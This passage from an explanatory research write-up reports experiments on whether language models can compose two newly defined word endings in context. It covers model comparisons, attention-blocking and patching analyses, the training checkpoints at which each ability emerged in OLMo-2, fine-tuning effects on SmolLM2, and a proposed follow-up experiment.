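| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 84% | 54% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 1.7B did far better than Pythia 12B. Pythia 12B copied well in the experiments with random tokens, but it almost never produced the missing combination.

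To find out what each model relied on, they blocked attention from the answer's position to particular words. Blocking the misleading ending ("um" in the example) made Pythia 2.8B prefer the right answer. Blocking the requested word ("many") made Qwen3 8B prefer the copied one. In another experiment, they replaced the model's internal representation of the requested word with one for its alternative. The Pythia models then gave the newly requested form on 59–69% of prompts if the prompt had shown that combination, but on no more than 8% if it hadn't. This suggests that the Pythia models could use the request to pick a form they had been shown, but usually couldn't use it to build a new one.

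#### The order in which the abilities appear

OLMo-2 7B has many public checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues could estimate when each ability appeared during training.

| Ability | Threshold | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the new word into the answer | 85% | 11 billion |
| Finding the first feature's ending | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writing a combination that the prompt has shown | 50% | 224 billion |
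| Finding the second feature's ending | 70% | 338 billion |
| Relying more on the request than on the closest example | – | 336–630 billion |
| Choosing the missing combination from four candidates | 25% (chance) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writing the missing combination | 15% | 3.6 trillion |

The abilities that appeared last have the lowest thresholds, so stricter thresholds can't explain the delay. After the model could look up each ending, it trained on more than a trillion more tokens before it could choose the right combination more often than chance.

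The order is less general than the table suggests. Of the 17 training runs they followed, seven ended above chance. In all seven, the request had outweighed the closest example at some checkpoint by the time accuracy passed chance. In some runs the closest example later outweighed the request, and one run had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint. When they replaced the endings with short codes, OLMo-2 7B wrote missing combinations after about 131 billion training tokens, long before it reliably wrote the combinations it had been shown.

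#### What further training changed

Yang and colleagues then trained SmolLM2 1.7B on another billion tokens. When 3% of the text was artificial documents that defined endings and asked for combinations, the model went from writing the right form on about 1% of prompts to 99%. Ordinary text made no difference, and neither did real passages that define a term and use it later.

With the 360-million-parameter version, the researchers tried to suppress copying by penalising the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer whenever they attended to the misleading ending. Those heads' attention to the ending fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the right form. Documents in which every requested combination had already appeared on another word worked about as well as documents that required a missing one, so the model didn't need practice with missing combinations specifically.

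The new skill was narrow. After similar training, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote the right form on at least 91% of prompts, but none improved overall on other tests of composition.

Another kind of training had almost the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2 1.7B on exercises that defined labels, terms or rules and asked questions that depended on them. Its accuracy at classifying real texts with made-up labels then rose by about 17 percentage points on two datasets and 4 on a third, but its accuracy on the made-up words didn't improve. Using arbitrary labels for familiar classes and joining two new endings seem to be separate skills, at least in this small model. Success on response-altered tasks is therefore weak evidence for a general ability to compose.

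The word "composition" also has a different meaning here. In Li and colleagues' formula, the output of one task is the input of the next. In "wug-or-nak", the two endings stand side by side, and neither depends on the other. The endings are also new, whereas the structured task hypothesis requires the parts to be familiar from training. At most, the model has learned from training how to look up two endings and join them. The results fit a hypothesis about combining familiar procedures, including lookup, but they are not evidence that a single arbitrary pair is a chain of familiar relations.

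### An experiment to separate composition from lookup

The same method would work for response-altered tasks. A prompt could pair all 14 DBpedia category names with random labels, but show example texts with those labels for only 12 of the categories. The query would be a text from one of the other two, such as an article about a school. A model can find the right label by classifying the text and then looking up "school" in the list, whereas copying the label of a similar text would give one of the 12 wrong labels. Leaving out two categories instead of one prevents a model from finding the answer by elimination alone. A further test could replace the model's internal representation of "school" with that of "village" and check whether the answer changes to the label for "village".

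To test the mapping itself, one could use a pair of words with a known link, such as "company" and "association", which are linked through "firm". With the pair in the prompt, the model could reach "association" either by copying it or by going through "firm". If it goes through "firm", that word should appear in its middle layers, and replacing it there with another word should change the answer. If it copies, the replacement should have little effect, but blocking attention to "association" in the prompt should remove most of the model's preference for it.
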